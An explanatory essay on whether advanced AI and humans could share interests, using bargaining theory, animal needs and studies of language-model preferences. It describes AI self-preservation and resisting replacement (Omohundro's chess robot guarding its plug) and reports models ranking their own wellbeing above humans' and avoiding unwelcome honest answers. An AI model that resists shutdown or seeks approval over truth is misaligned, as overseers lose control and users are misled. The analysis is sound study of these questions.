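# Would advanced AI share interests with humans, and when would divergent goals make cooperation impossible?

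## What does it mean for humans and an AI to have interests in common?

Advanced AI here means systems that match or exceed people at most kinds of work. Researchers disagree about whether humans could live on good terms with such systems if the systems pursued goals of their own. Some expect the two to need each other, much as trading partners do. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) finds versions of this view among economists, heads of AI companies and legal scholars, and argues against it. Others expect an AI's goals to diverge from human ones, and humans to lose out once the AI is stronger. People on both sides often mean different things by "shared interests".

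In bargaining theory, two agents can cooperate if both prefer some outcome to what each would get without an agreement. Their goals need not match, and neither has to care about the other. For humans and an AI, the important questions are whether such outcomes would be available and how good they would be for the humans.

### Interests, preferences and goals

An agent's interests are whatever makes things go better or worse for it, whether or not it currently wants them. Its preferences are what it would choose, as shown by its actual choices or by what it says on reflection. The two often differ. For example, someone who skips a vaccination out of fear of needles prefers to stay at home, even though being immune is in their interest.

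An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve something else. For a person saving up to sail round the world, the voyage is the final goal and the money is instrumental. Agents with unrelated final goals may still want the same means. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), gives the standard version of this idea, called instrumental convergence: more power, autonomy and resources will help an AI achieve its goals, whatever they are. Humans also want power, autonomy and resources.

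Saying that an AI has goals or interests need not imply that it has a mind. Mohseni infers AI systems' preferences from what they reliably do, as economists infer a shopper's preferences from purchases, and makes no claim about their inner states. In this sense a chess program "wants" to win, and its opponents do well to assume so. Nobody knows whether an AI has a welfare of its own, so "better for the AI" will mean only that it gets further toward its goals. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems then has an interest in a reliable power supply, even if nothing in its behaviour yet shows any concern for one.

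### Three meanings of "shared interests"

Having interests in common sometimes means that both parties want the same outcome. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds a formal game on this idea. A human and a robot receive the same payoff, the human's reward, but at the start only the human knows what that reward depends on. In one example, the pair make office supplies, and the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If the human values paperclips and staples equally, at 0.5 points each, the mixed batch is worth 50 points and a batch of one kind only 45. If the human values a paperclip at 0.8 and a staple at 0.2, the mixed batch is still worth 50, but 90 paperclips are worth 72. So the robot does better by finding out what the human likes, the human does better by showing it, and neither has any reason to mislead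 the other.

Agents that share a goal can still fail to achieve it together. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one language model on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. Both models aimed to clear the road, but together they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Because the models' goals did not conflict, better communication can in principle fix this kind of coordination failure.

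Having interests in common can also mean that both parties want the same kind of thing, each for itself. This is much less reassuring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot can learn that its owner desires coffee by watching the owner in the morning, but that nobody wants the robot to desire coffee too. The owner wants a robot that wants the *owner* to have coffee. A robot that copied the desire word for word ("I should have coffee") would resemble its owner more closely, but it would compete with the owner for the coffee.

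Philosophers call expressions such as "I" and "here" indexical because their reference depends on who uses them and where. An indexical interest similarly refers to its holder, as in my survival, my status, or my control over what I own. Two agents can have the same kind of indexical interest and still be rivals. Hammond and colleagues make the same distinction using the example of a prize. Two contestants who both want to win it have symmetric goals but opposed preferences about who wins, whereas two members of a team that wins or loses together agree about every outcome. An impartial interest does not refer to its holder, so an agent with an impartial interest in survival would care about humans' survival as well as its own.

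This distinction matters for any argument that AI will be safe because it will resemble people. Suppose an AI's training gave it a drive for self-preservation as strong as any human's. If the drive is indexical, so that the AI wants its own survival, it will not give way to humans when there is only enough electricity for one or the other. But two strangers in a leaking boat will both bail, even if each cares only about their own survival. Whether indexical interests make the parties rivals depends on whether what they want is scarce and whether one can get it without the other.

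The remaining meaning is that the parties want different but compatible things. A data centre turns electricity into computation and waste heat. If an AI wants the computation and the people nearby want warm houses, both can get what they want without valuing what the other values. Most trade between people works like this. So does much of civil life under law, which is why the economist Robin Hanson, according to Mohseni, puts a law that all parties accept ahead of everything else. But the AI and the householders both need electricity to get what they want, and when it runs short, wanting different things no longer keeps them from conflict.

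### From identical to opposed interests

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda, sorts interactions by how far the parties' payoffs move together. They range from pure common interest, where anything that helps one party helps the other, to pure conflict, where any gain for one is a loss for the other. Everything in between has mixed motives, and only pure conflict rules out cooperation. The economist Thomas Schelling, who introduced the term "mixed motive", explained it as "the mixture of mutual dependence and conflict, of partnership and competition" (quoted in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*, 2020).

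Pure conflict is also rare, at least in theory. When two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* finds some common interest in the overwhelming majority of them. Adding a third player makes pure conflict rarer still, since two of the three can usually gain by cooperating. Hammond and colleagues likewise hold that in the vast majority of real strategic interactions, the parties' objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed.

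The count of games offers some comfort, but it is weak evidence about any particular relationship. It assumes that every arrangement of payoffs is equally likely, and nobody has shown that humans and AI systems will face one drawn at random. Rankings also don't show how much the players value each outcome, so a game counts as mixed even if the common interest in it is almost nothing.

Where humans and an AI fall on this range depends partly on the AI's degree of alignment, which is the weight its goals give to human welfare. Mohseni writes this as a number between 0 and 1. At 1, the AI cares only about human welfare, so its interests and those of humans are identical. At 0, human welfare has no weight in its goals. The numbers in between depend on the units used to measure each side's payoffs, so a figure of 0.9 means little by itself. An AI at 0 is indifferent to humans, not hostile. But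 if it and humans both want a fixed stock of land or energy, every unit one side gets is lost to the other, so their interests in dividing that stock are directly opposed.

### The bargaining range

Even then there is usually something to agree on, because both sides lose something by fighting over the stock. The political scientist James Fearon made this point about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). The disagreement point is what each side gets if they reach no agreement, including any losses from conflict. The bargaining range is the set of outcomes that both sides prefer to the disagreement point. Two parties have overlapping interests when this set is not empty.

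Suppose that sides A and B contest one unit of resources. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, but each side loses 0.1 in the fighting. A would win with probability 0.7, so A can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a fight, and B can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. A will therefore turn down any split that gives it less than 0.6, and B will turn down any split that gives A more than 0.8. Any split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves both better off than fighting. If A gets 0.7, for instance, each side is better off by the 0.1 it would have lost in a fight.

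In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range for A's share runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, though never above 1. Fearon assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide what they are contesting. He thinks none of these assumptions is especially strong for states.

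Now let A grow stronger. The table keeps B's cost of fighting at 0.1 and changes A's chance of winning and A's cost.

| A's chance of winning | A's cost of fighting | A's share, if both are to gain | B's share, if both are to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 to 1.00 | 0 to 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0 to 0.02 |
| 1.00 | 0 | none | none |

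The range closes only in the last row, where A is certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, so it gains nothing by agreeing. Just short of that point, peace is still possible because B would prefer even a tiny share to a fight that would harm it and that it would almost certainly lose. But B can get no more than 0.02 of the resources.

The most that B can obtain is 1 − *p* + *c*<sub>A</sub>, which is its own chance of winning plus the cost it can impose on A. B's own cost does not raise this maximum, because it makes B willing to accept less without making A offer more. If B stands for humanity, then leverage protects humanity in the bargain, meaning what humans can withhold from an AI or the costs they can impose on it if bargaining fails. Withholding matters only to the extent that the AI still needs what humans provide, so leverage depends on the AI's independence, the fraction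 of its output that it could still produce if humans stopped contributing.

Bargaining can fail without a war. Mohseni treats disagreement as whatever happens once the parties stop cooperating, which could be as undramatic as an AI outbidding people for land and energy. Goldstein applies the bargaining model only to AI systems with roughly human levels of power. He thinks far stronger systems would leave no strategic questions, just as there are none between a walker and the ant-hill under his boot. The table matches his view of this extreme, but it also suggests that the change is gradual as AI systems approach that level of power.

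Fearon's model gives some grounds for optimism because it measures what each side would lose by fighting relative to what it could win. If A has little use for what B holds, even a minor fight is a large loss by that measure, and A will concede a good deal to avoid it. An AI that could have enough resources might be in this position. An AI with an insatiable goal, one that more resources always serve, would continue to value what the other side holds.

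### Worse off than before

So far the comparison has been between agreeing and not agreeing. An agreement can also be compared with the pre-AI baseline, which is how well off humans were before AI existed. This baseline can be higher than humans' disagreement point, and bargaining theory doesn't imply any relationship between the two.

If A in the first row of the table is an AI and B is humanity, humans can get at most 0.4 of the unit by agreement. They would be right to accept, since fighting would leave them with 0.2 on average. But they had the whole unit before the AI arrived, so they would still have lost more than half of it.

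This leaves out what the AI adds. Suppose its technology triples what every unit of resources yields, whoever holds it, while the losses from fighting stay the same fraction of the total. A share of 0.4 is then worth 1.2 to humans, more than the 1 they started with, while a share of 0.2 is worth only 0.6. Humans break even at a share of one third, which is inside the bargaining range, so whether the AI's arrival leaves them better or worse off depends on where in the range the two sides settle. In the third row, where humans can get at most 0.02, productivity would have to rise more than fiftyfold before any agreement available to them left them better off than they were before the AI. Fiftyfold growth may not be out of the question for an economy run by advanced AI, but it is a lot to rely on, and some of what people need, such as land, does not multiply with output.

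The claim that cooperation between humans and AI would be impossible therefore differs from the claim that it would leave humans worse off than before, though people on both sides often confuse the two. Cooperation is impossible only if the bargaining range is empty. In this model, that requires an AI that wants what humans hold, gives no weight to their welfare, needs nothing from them and would lose nothing by taking it. Humans can end up worse off simply because they lack the leverage to hold out for a share that would restore their baseline. Mohseni stresses that an agreement can be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both parties while leaving the weaker one worse off than if the two had never met. Evidence that war would be wasteful for an AI is thus a reason to expect a deal but not to expect good terms for humans, and evidence that the terms would be bad does not show that the AI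 would rather fight.

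## Which interests do humans share with other vertebrates, and would an AI have them?

Whether humans and an AI have anything to agree on depends on what each needs. Some human needs vary little between cultures or even species. People of all political and religious views have to eat, and so do dogs and trout. One hopeful argument is that such needs are old and stable, so advanced AI would not make them go away, and if an AI had them too, it would have something in common with humans from the start.

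### Needs older than any culture

All vertebrates need to stay alive, take in energy, keep within a tolerable temperature range and avoid injury. Many can feel pain, though biologists still disagree about fish. Many also care for their young and seek company. These needs come from a vertebrate's body and evolutionary history, and the arrival of AI changes neither. We can therefore be more confident that people will need air, food and warmth in a hundred years than we can be about any political ideal.

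The argument doesn't seem to have a standard statement, but one can build it from comparative biology. Sarma and Hay (2016) come closest to stating it in *Mammalian Value Systems*. They divide human values into those that all mammals have, those that come from human cognition, and those that come from several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian values, they rely on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven emotional systems common to mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Each has typical behaviours and, except perhaps for play, fairly well-defined brain regions. The grief system, for instance, produces a young animal's distress when it loses its carer. These circuits lie mostly below the neocortex, the part of the brain that differs most between species.

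*Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) suggests that other vertebrates may share some of this equipment. Some evidence comes from the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain structure that Sarma and Hay list under rage, fear and grief. Anand's *The Missing Instinct*, a newsletter article about a 2024 review, reports that biologists have found this structure in every group of vertebrates they have studied, from lampreys to humans, and that it is central to defence, feeding and reproduction. The case is weaker for the social needs. Humans share care of young and the need for company with other mammals and most birds, but not with vertebrates in general. Sea turtles, for example, bury their eggs and leave them.

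Many of these needs are interests that people never form preferences about. Few people have any view about the acidity of their blood, yet they would soon die if it left a narrow range. *EA's brain-over-body bias and the embodied value problem*, an essay on AI alignment, gives blood pressure, blood sugar, body temperature and fluid balance as other examples. An AI that relied only on what people say they want could miss all of these.

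At its strongest, the argument for continuity gives an AI a first guess about what people value. Sarma and Hay propose that an AI unsure of human values should start from mammalian values and correct that guess by observing people. They also suspect that many human conflicts are shallower than they look. If one friend wants Indian food and the other Italian, the first may like spice and the second noodles, and a Thai restaurant would suit them both.

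But an AI can know what humans need without caring whether they get it. The essay on embodied values points out that the anatomical knowledge a medical robot needs would also make a weapon more effective. The argument supports cooperation only if the AI has similar needs itself or some other reason to respect human needs.

### Which of these needs would an AI have?

Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, stresses that humans have much in common even with bats, bees and octopuses. When a bird flies off as someone approaches, people understand why, because they run from danger too. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence, to be far harder to understand. It would not fear the same poisons, have kin as animals do, or age at a similar pace, and it could easily copy its own mind. But he thinks any generally intelligent agent would need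 some drives, above all self-preservation.

| Human need | Nearest equivalent in an AI | Would almost any long-term goal produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Staying alive | Continuing to run, or having copies that do | Yes |
| Energy | Electricity | Yes |
| A habitable temperature | Cooling for its hardware | Only as far as the hardware requires |
| Avoiding injury and pain | Avoiding damage | Yes for damage, no for pain |
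| Care of young | Perhaps concern for copies or successors | No |
| Company | Access to useful partners | No, only while they are useful |

An AI has a body of sorts. The essay on embodied values imagines people who have uploaded their minds to solar-powered servers in orbit, and it treats the servers as their new bodies, with needs of their own. A data centre that runs an AI likewise needs power, cooling, spare parts and protection from attack.

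The overlap between human and AI needs is less comforting than it first appears. An AI would most likely share human needs for things the two might compete over, such as energy and secure sites, but would most likely lack the needs that lead people to look after one another.

### Drives that almost any goal would produce

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the best-known argument for instrumental convergence in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless the designers counteract it. His example is a robot built only to play chess.

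Suppose the robot always chooses whatever leads to the most wins, and it expects to play 900 more games and win 60% of them, or 540. If its owner unplugs it today, it will win none, so staying plugged in serves its goal even though nobody gave it a fear of death. Keeping the owner away from the plug might take up the time for 50 games, but the robot would still expect to win 510 of the remaining 850.

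Resources matter for the same reason. If a faster computer would raise its success rate to 80%, the robot could expect 720 wins, so the computer is worth up to 180 wins to it. Omohundro points out in Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) that money would help too, since the robot could spend it on chess books and tutors. The robot also has a reason to resist changes to its goal, because a machine reprogrammed to play draughts would win fewer chess games, though Omohundro allows that some exceptional systems would want to change their goals. This reasoning depends little on chess, since a robot that wanted to cure malaria would also do better with more computing power and no interruptions.

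Suppose the owner wants to replace the robot with a newer model that would win 70% of the remaining games, or 630. The old robot should welcome the change if its goal is impartial, meaning it wants games won no matter which machine wins them, but resist if its goal is indexical, meaning it wants to win them itself. Even the impartial robot may resist, though, because, as Omohundro observes, a system can be surer of its own commitment to its goal than of anyone else's. Say the old robot thinks there is only an 80% chance that the new one will really try to win, and expects no wins from it otherwise. It then expects 0.8 × 630 = 504 wins if it is replaced and 540 if it carries on, so it would act as if it valued its own survival even though it doesn't.

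Conflict over resources depends on scarcity, but self-preservation can set humans and an AI against each other even when resources are plentiful. People who don't fully trust a powerful AI will want to be able to switch it off for their own safety. The AI will try to prevent this because it can't pursue its goal while switched off, so whatever makes one side safer endangers the other.

The same drives give an AI some reasons to avoid a fight, since it has something to lose and fighting wastes resources it could use for its goal. In his talk for Self-Aware Systems, *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro called some of the resulting traits good and others disturbing. But he also expects AI systems to spread copies of themselves to different places, so that losing one matters less. In Fearon's model of bargaining, that weakens humans' position. If humans' chance of winning is 0.1 and the AI's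 loss from fighting is 0.1, humans can get up to 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 of what the two sides are contesting. If copies reduce the AI's loss to 0.01, the most humans can get is 0.11.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), on the blog Responsible Intelligent Systems, criticizes Omohundro's argument, taking him to be claiming that for a goal-seeking system the end always justifies the means. The argument is much weaker if the system has limited goals or several goals. A robot whose only goal is to win this afternoon's game has no reason to keep itself running after the game, and one that also gives weight to its owner's wishes may let the owner switch it off.

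Designers can try to build in that kind of deference. Sarma and Hay quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that a machine should have no innate desire to protect itself and should start out uncertain about what humans value. Such a robot could treat a hand reaching for the plug as evidence that its owner would be better off with the robot switched off. Its uncertainty about human values would make it give way. Leaving out an innate desire to survive is not enough, since Omohundro's robot had none either.

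### A need that an AI would lack

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022) asks what would happen if there were so many AIs that this heat began to restrict life on Earth. The AIs might be indifferent, or they might decide that humans would be safer as uploaded minds and not let humans choose.

The effect is negligible today. A planet radiates heat roughly in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so radiating 4% more heat requires a temperature about 1% higher. Earth averages about 288 kelvin (15°C), so a 1% rise is nearly 3°C, before any further effects from melting ice or changing clouds. To add that much heat, an AI economy would have to use well over 200 times as much energy as humanity uses now, and get it from sources other than the sunlight that Earth already absorbs. Energy use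 would reach that level after only about eight doublings.

An AI would have some interest in a cool planet, because hardware is easier to cool in cold surroundings. But it could cool its machines better or move them if the planet warmed, while crops and people depend on the climate. So the AI could make Earth much worse for humans without wanting anything they have, just by getting rid of something it doesn't want, such as waste heat.

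Suppose that the AI would lose 5 units of value by moving its hottest computations into space, and that humans would lose 50 if it left them on Earth. If humans can offer the AI anything it values at more than 5, both sides can gain from a deal. If the AI gives human losses more than a tenth of the weight it gives its own, it will move the computations without being offered anything. If neither is true, it has no reason to move them, even though humans lose ten times as much as it would lose by moving them.

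Designers might avoid the problem by choosing what AI systems need or value. Participants at a 2019 meeting, summarised by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues in *Artificial General Intelligence*, asked whether people could program AIs to be "complementary to human environment and human wellness", but left the question open.

### Could an AI come to care about people?

An AI that cared about people would have a reason to keep the planet habitable for them, whether or not it needed the same conditions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that intelligence alone would not supply this motive, because an agent of any intelligence could, with minor qualifications, have any final goal. According to the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, human minds occupy a tiny region in the space of possible minds, and very different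 minds are unlikely to share the complex motives of humans and other mammals.

People will choose an AI's training, data and tasks rather than pick a possible mind at random, so the size of the space of possible minds doesn't settle the question. Sarma and Hay accept Bostrom's point and still hope to build an AI with mammalian values. They distinguish between anthropomorphic bias, or assuming that an AI will resemble people, and anthropomorphic design, or making it resemble them. MIRI's claim is a good objection to the bias, but it doesn't show that the design is impossible.

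An AI might also acquire such motives without anyone designing them. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter about cooperation between humans and AIs, uses parental love as an example. Evolution favoured parental care because it helped pass on genes, but parents love their children for their own sake. What was instrumental for evolution became what the authors call a felt goal, and they see no reason why this could not happen in AI systems. An AI that spent years working with people because it was useful might end up valuing them.

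This suggests one way an unfamiliar mind could come to care, though it isn't meant as a reply to MIRI. Foresight uses the example to show how hard it is to predict the goals of non-human minds. That caution is warranted, because the process could turn any instrumental goal into a felt one. An AI that came to value cooperation with humans this way would keep valuing it after it had stopped being useful, but the same process could give an AI an insatiable goal of acquiring resources.

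An AI also might not need felt goals at all. Animals evolved feelings that usually lead to useful behaviour because they could not work out how their actions would affect their genes. An AI might be able to work out the consequences of its actions directly. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that humans investigate a strange noise because they feel curious, but a different kind of mind could do so because it had learned from past cases that investigating is often useful. Similarly, an AI could treat a trading partner well because it expected to trade again, and stop if it no longer expected to.

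Kindness may therefore have to be built in. An AI that learned from its surroundings would need something like curiosity, and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to people and learn from them, but neither would make it sympathetic. If its designers rewarded it for satisfying its curiosity and making them money, it could become very good at inventing solar cells without caring about people. Some psychopaths understand honour and fairness perfectly well but are not moved by them. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) similarly credits current AI systems with skills such as detecting distress and adjusting their tone, but not with full human emotions.

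Adults learn most of their long-term goals, such as a career or a cause, from the people around them. An AI that learned from human culture might acquire many of the same goals. But human learning seems to depend on some innate capacity for empathy, and designers who wanted an AI to have this capacity would first need to know how it works. Language models may be acquiring social motives another way, from the enormous amount of human writing they are trained on. Researchers can test this by measuring what the models prefer.

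*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving AI agents some of the vulnerability of living things. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, and starts again when it fails. The proposed agents would be mortal, meaning they could enter states from which they could never recover. To avoid those states, they would try to preserve their empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next, which is zero when the agent can do nothing.

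Other agents can matter to an AI because they can expand or limit its options. For example, a rescue robot that depends on a human to replace its battery has a reason to keep that human safe. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that an agent may also come to treat reliable partners as part of itself and so extend its care for itself to them.

The proposal's authors have not yet tested it. They expect cooperation to help most where agents depend on one another, so the argument is weakest for an AI that has become independent of humans, unless it has by then come to value them for their own sake. Their agent would also have a built-in drive to survive, which Russell wants designers to leave out. If the care failed to develop, that drive would still give the AI more reason to resist shutdown.

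### What shared needs have done for animals

The way humans treat farm animals gives reason to doubt that shared needs are enough. People share every need in the table with pigs and cows, including company and care of young, and have the emotional systems to sympathise with them, but still farm them for meat and milk. The human interest in cheap food conflicts with the animals' interest in staying alive and avoiding pain, and the animals can do almost nothing to change the outcome.

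Pets do better. Bayesian Investor notes that cats have been remarkably successful at getting humans to feed them, stroke them and pay for their medical care. But humans also cooperate to spay them, and cats can't take part in that decision. Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that cooks the family dog because it recognises the dog's nutritional value but not the family's attachment to it. They admit that it would be hard to tell the robot exactly which animals people love and which they eat, and that people do both with some farm animals.

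An AI that adopted human values would also adopt this treatment of animals. Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the Wild Animal Initiative, estimated in March 2026 that if AGI goes well for humans, there is about a 30% chance it will go well for animals. He expects a successfully aligned AI to have roughly the values of an average person today, and those values permit a great deal of suffering on farms. The figure is his personal judgement and partly reflects his definitions. He counts AGI as going well for humans even if they are no better off than now, but for animals only if their lives clearly improve, to the point where good experiences outweigh bad ones.

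Giving animals much more weight could be dangerous for humans. Eckerström Liedholm warns that an AI that simply added up the welfare of every creature might treat human extinction as minor damage if the extinction helped enough tiny marine animals. Humans and those animals would share an interest in staying alive, but the AI would favor the animals because there are more of them.

Humans have some advantages in dealing with an AI that pigs lack in dealing with farmers, since humans can design the AI, negotiate with it and make promises to it. Conflicts of interest can also end without either side coming to care more about the other. Eckerström Liedholm thinks AGI might make cultivated meat, which is grown from cells without raising an animal, so cheap that farming animals stops being worthwhile. People would then spare farm animals because they had a cheaper way to get meat.

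## What do the goals of AI systems built so far look like?

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude learn first from human writing and then from human approval. If this training gave them human interests, people would have more in common with them than with Omohundro's chess robot. Researchers have looked for such interests by having models choose between outcomes thousands of times and by putting them in situations where they could protect themselves or their goals at someone else's expense.

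### Learning from text and from approval

In the first stage of training, developers have a model predict the next word in a large body of text and adjust it to predict more accurately. Predicting what a grieving person will write next takes some grasp of what grieving people want. A model might acquire human concerns this way, or it might only learn to portray them, as an actor can play a miser without being greedy. In the second stage, people rate the model's answers, and the developers adjust it to give more answers like the highly rated ones. This could produce a goal of helping people or a goal of winning their approval, because both lead to the same answers whenever the raters judge well.

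Suppose the raters judge 95 out of 100 answers correctly but prefer a pleasing falsehood in the other 5 cases. A model that aims to tell the truth gets their approval 95 times, while one that aims for approval gets it all 100 times. Training therefore rewards both goals equally in 95 cases and rewards the wrong one, seeking approval, in the other 5.

Models can also learn both cooperation and coercion from human text. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, point out that it records ultimatums and unequal treaties as well as kindness and mutual aid. They argue that approval training makes the cooperative patterns more prominent without removing the coercive ones, so a model may fall back on threats in situations where people have often used them. Much of what people write about their own interests is also indexical, so a model that copied it might want its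 own survival, as the robot might want its own coffee.

Models have learned what people want, but that doesn't make them care about it. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked 2,907 Americans to choose between pairs of life stories that differed in income, length of life and other ways. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 make the same choices while acting as a human. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, and the researchers estimate that it identified the majority preference in 86 to 92% of pairs. Nobody had yet published the participants' answers, so the model could not have looked them up.

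### What models choose when they have to choose

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested what models prefer when they are not playing a human. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders and counted the answers.

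They used the counts to estimate a utility for each outcome, which measures how much the model favours it. Answers vary from one attempt to the next, so each utility has an average *μ* and a spread *σ*. The chance that a model picks *x* over *y* is Φ((*μ*<sub>x</sub> − *μ*<sub>y</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>x</sub>² + *σ*<sub>y</sub>²)), where Φ converts the gap into a probability using the normal curve. If *x* averages 1, *y* averages 0 and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should pick *x* about 92% of the time.

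Such numbers describe a model well only if its choices are consistent. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences, choosing *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, in a quarter of all triples. For the largest models, Mazeika's team found circular preferences in fewer than 1% of triples. The larger models' preferences were also more alike, perhaps because the models had learned from much the same text.

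The best-known results concern how models weigh one life against another. For each group, the researchers fitted a curve *U* = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the number of lives or years of healthy life at stake. If two groups have *a* = 1 and the second group's *b* is higher by 2.3 (roughly ln 10), one life in the second group counts as much as ten in the first. The answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. By the same method, it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans.

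Taken literally, this would be an indexical interest that conflicts with human ones. But GPT-4o never gave anything up, and Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny such a ranking when asked directly. The exchange rates also seem to come much closer to 1:1 when models reason before answering. More encouragingly, the team also found that larger models tended to dislike outcomes that would give an AI power through physical force, although a few capable ones did not.

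*Utility Engineering* relied on what models said they would prefer. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. In one experiment, models could do either a short or a long version of the same job. They chose the short version more often when the job was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The models also preferred abstract, reflective questions to nearly everything real people had asked. When the researchers gave them free time to write, 336 of their 400 essays were contemplative, and memory and attention were the most common topics.

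Wang and colleagues call such preferences private because they neither promote nor threaten human goals. They think training doesn't easily explain these preferences, because developers want models that will do tedious work. But people dislike tedious work too and have written about it at length, so the models may have picked up the aversion from human text. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no access to models that had been through only the first stage of training. Either way, people can easily accommodate an AI that would like to write essays about silence, much as the data centre and its neighbours could both get what they wanted.

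One of the findings does look like a result of approval training. Models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. The size of the effect implies that a model would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time. People often need unwelcome news, so a model that wanted to help would answer, while one that wanted approval would look for a different question. Nobody would notice this difference in ordinary use.

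### Do models care about their own welfare, or each other's?

A model might prefer some tasks without anything being good or bad for it. *AI Wellbeing* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026), a successor to *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure something closer to pleasure and pain. Ren's team showed models records of two conversations, presented as the models' own, and asked which had made them happier. Conversations involving kindness or creative work ranked high, while those with abusive users ranked low. Models also tried to end bad conversations when they could. The team does not claim that the models are conscious.

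In *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), the philosopher Iwan Williams doubts that these methods detect feelings of any kind, conscious or not. Williams argues that a model could give the same answers because it prefers some conversations, judges them to be better, or is playing a character who would enjoy them. Ren's team also asked 42 models to rate their happiness from 1 to 7, and these ratings correlated only moderately with the comparisons (0.47 on average).

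Models also show some regard for one another. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports on five models in seven settings where AIs manage or experiment on other AIs. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most likely to support a distressed AI working under it, and the most likely to give the AIs in its experiments a way to leave. This concern could be carried over from humans, who also comfort distressed colleagues. Humans would benefit if it extended to them, but it could also lead AIs with harmful goals to help each other. The experiments don't show whether a model would favor humans or AIs if their welfare conflicted.

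### Do the preferences survive a change of wording?

Critics doubt that forced choices reveal preferences at all. *Utility Engineering* gave models no way to say that they had no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when 24 models could also answer that the two choices were equal or that it depended, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time.

The order of the options also affects the answers. In the experiment with questions, six of Wang's 20 models favored one position so strongly that they would choose the option there at least 76% of the time when both options were equally attractive. Asking each question in both orders removes this bias from the average, but it doesn't show that the answers express a preference. A model that always answers "A" will pick every outcome exactly half the time, which can be mistaken for weighing the outcomes and finding them equally good.

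A model's choices can also depend on the language and wording of the question. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes a test of eight models on 18 dilemmas. Translating the dilemmas into English moved the models' choice probabilities by about 0.20 on average, and each model reversed its answer on two to six of them. Blumer (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, found that models have strong, repeatable preferences about things like a word's length and sound, and that small changes in the question can make these preferences appear or disappear.

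A harder test is whether a model's preferences stay consistent when the options themselves change. If a model prefers *A* to *B*, it should also prefer an improved version of *A* to *B*. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and had models choose between every version and each of 30 fixed alternatives. A model passes on a given outcome and alternative if it picks each version at least as often as every less attractive one. The table gives the pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4, with and without time to reason.

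| Model | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict. A dip from 50% to 48% between neighbouring versions counts as a failure, and random answers would almost never pass. So these models do have some preferences, but far less orderly ones than the rarity of circular preferences suggested. The largest model was also less consistent than the middle one, which counts against the idea that values become coherent just because models get larger.

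This is worrying for anyone hoping to make agreements with AI systems. The idea of a bargaining range depends on each side having a settled view of which outcomes are better than its disagreement point. If an AI would accept a deal under one description and reject it under another, neither side can rely on the deal. But a model with preferences this loose has no settled hostile goal either.

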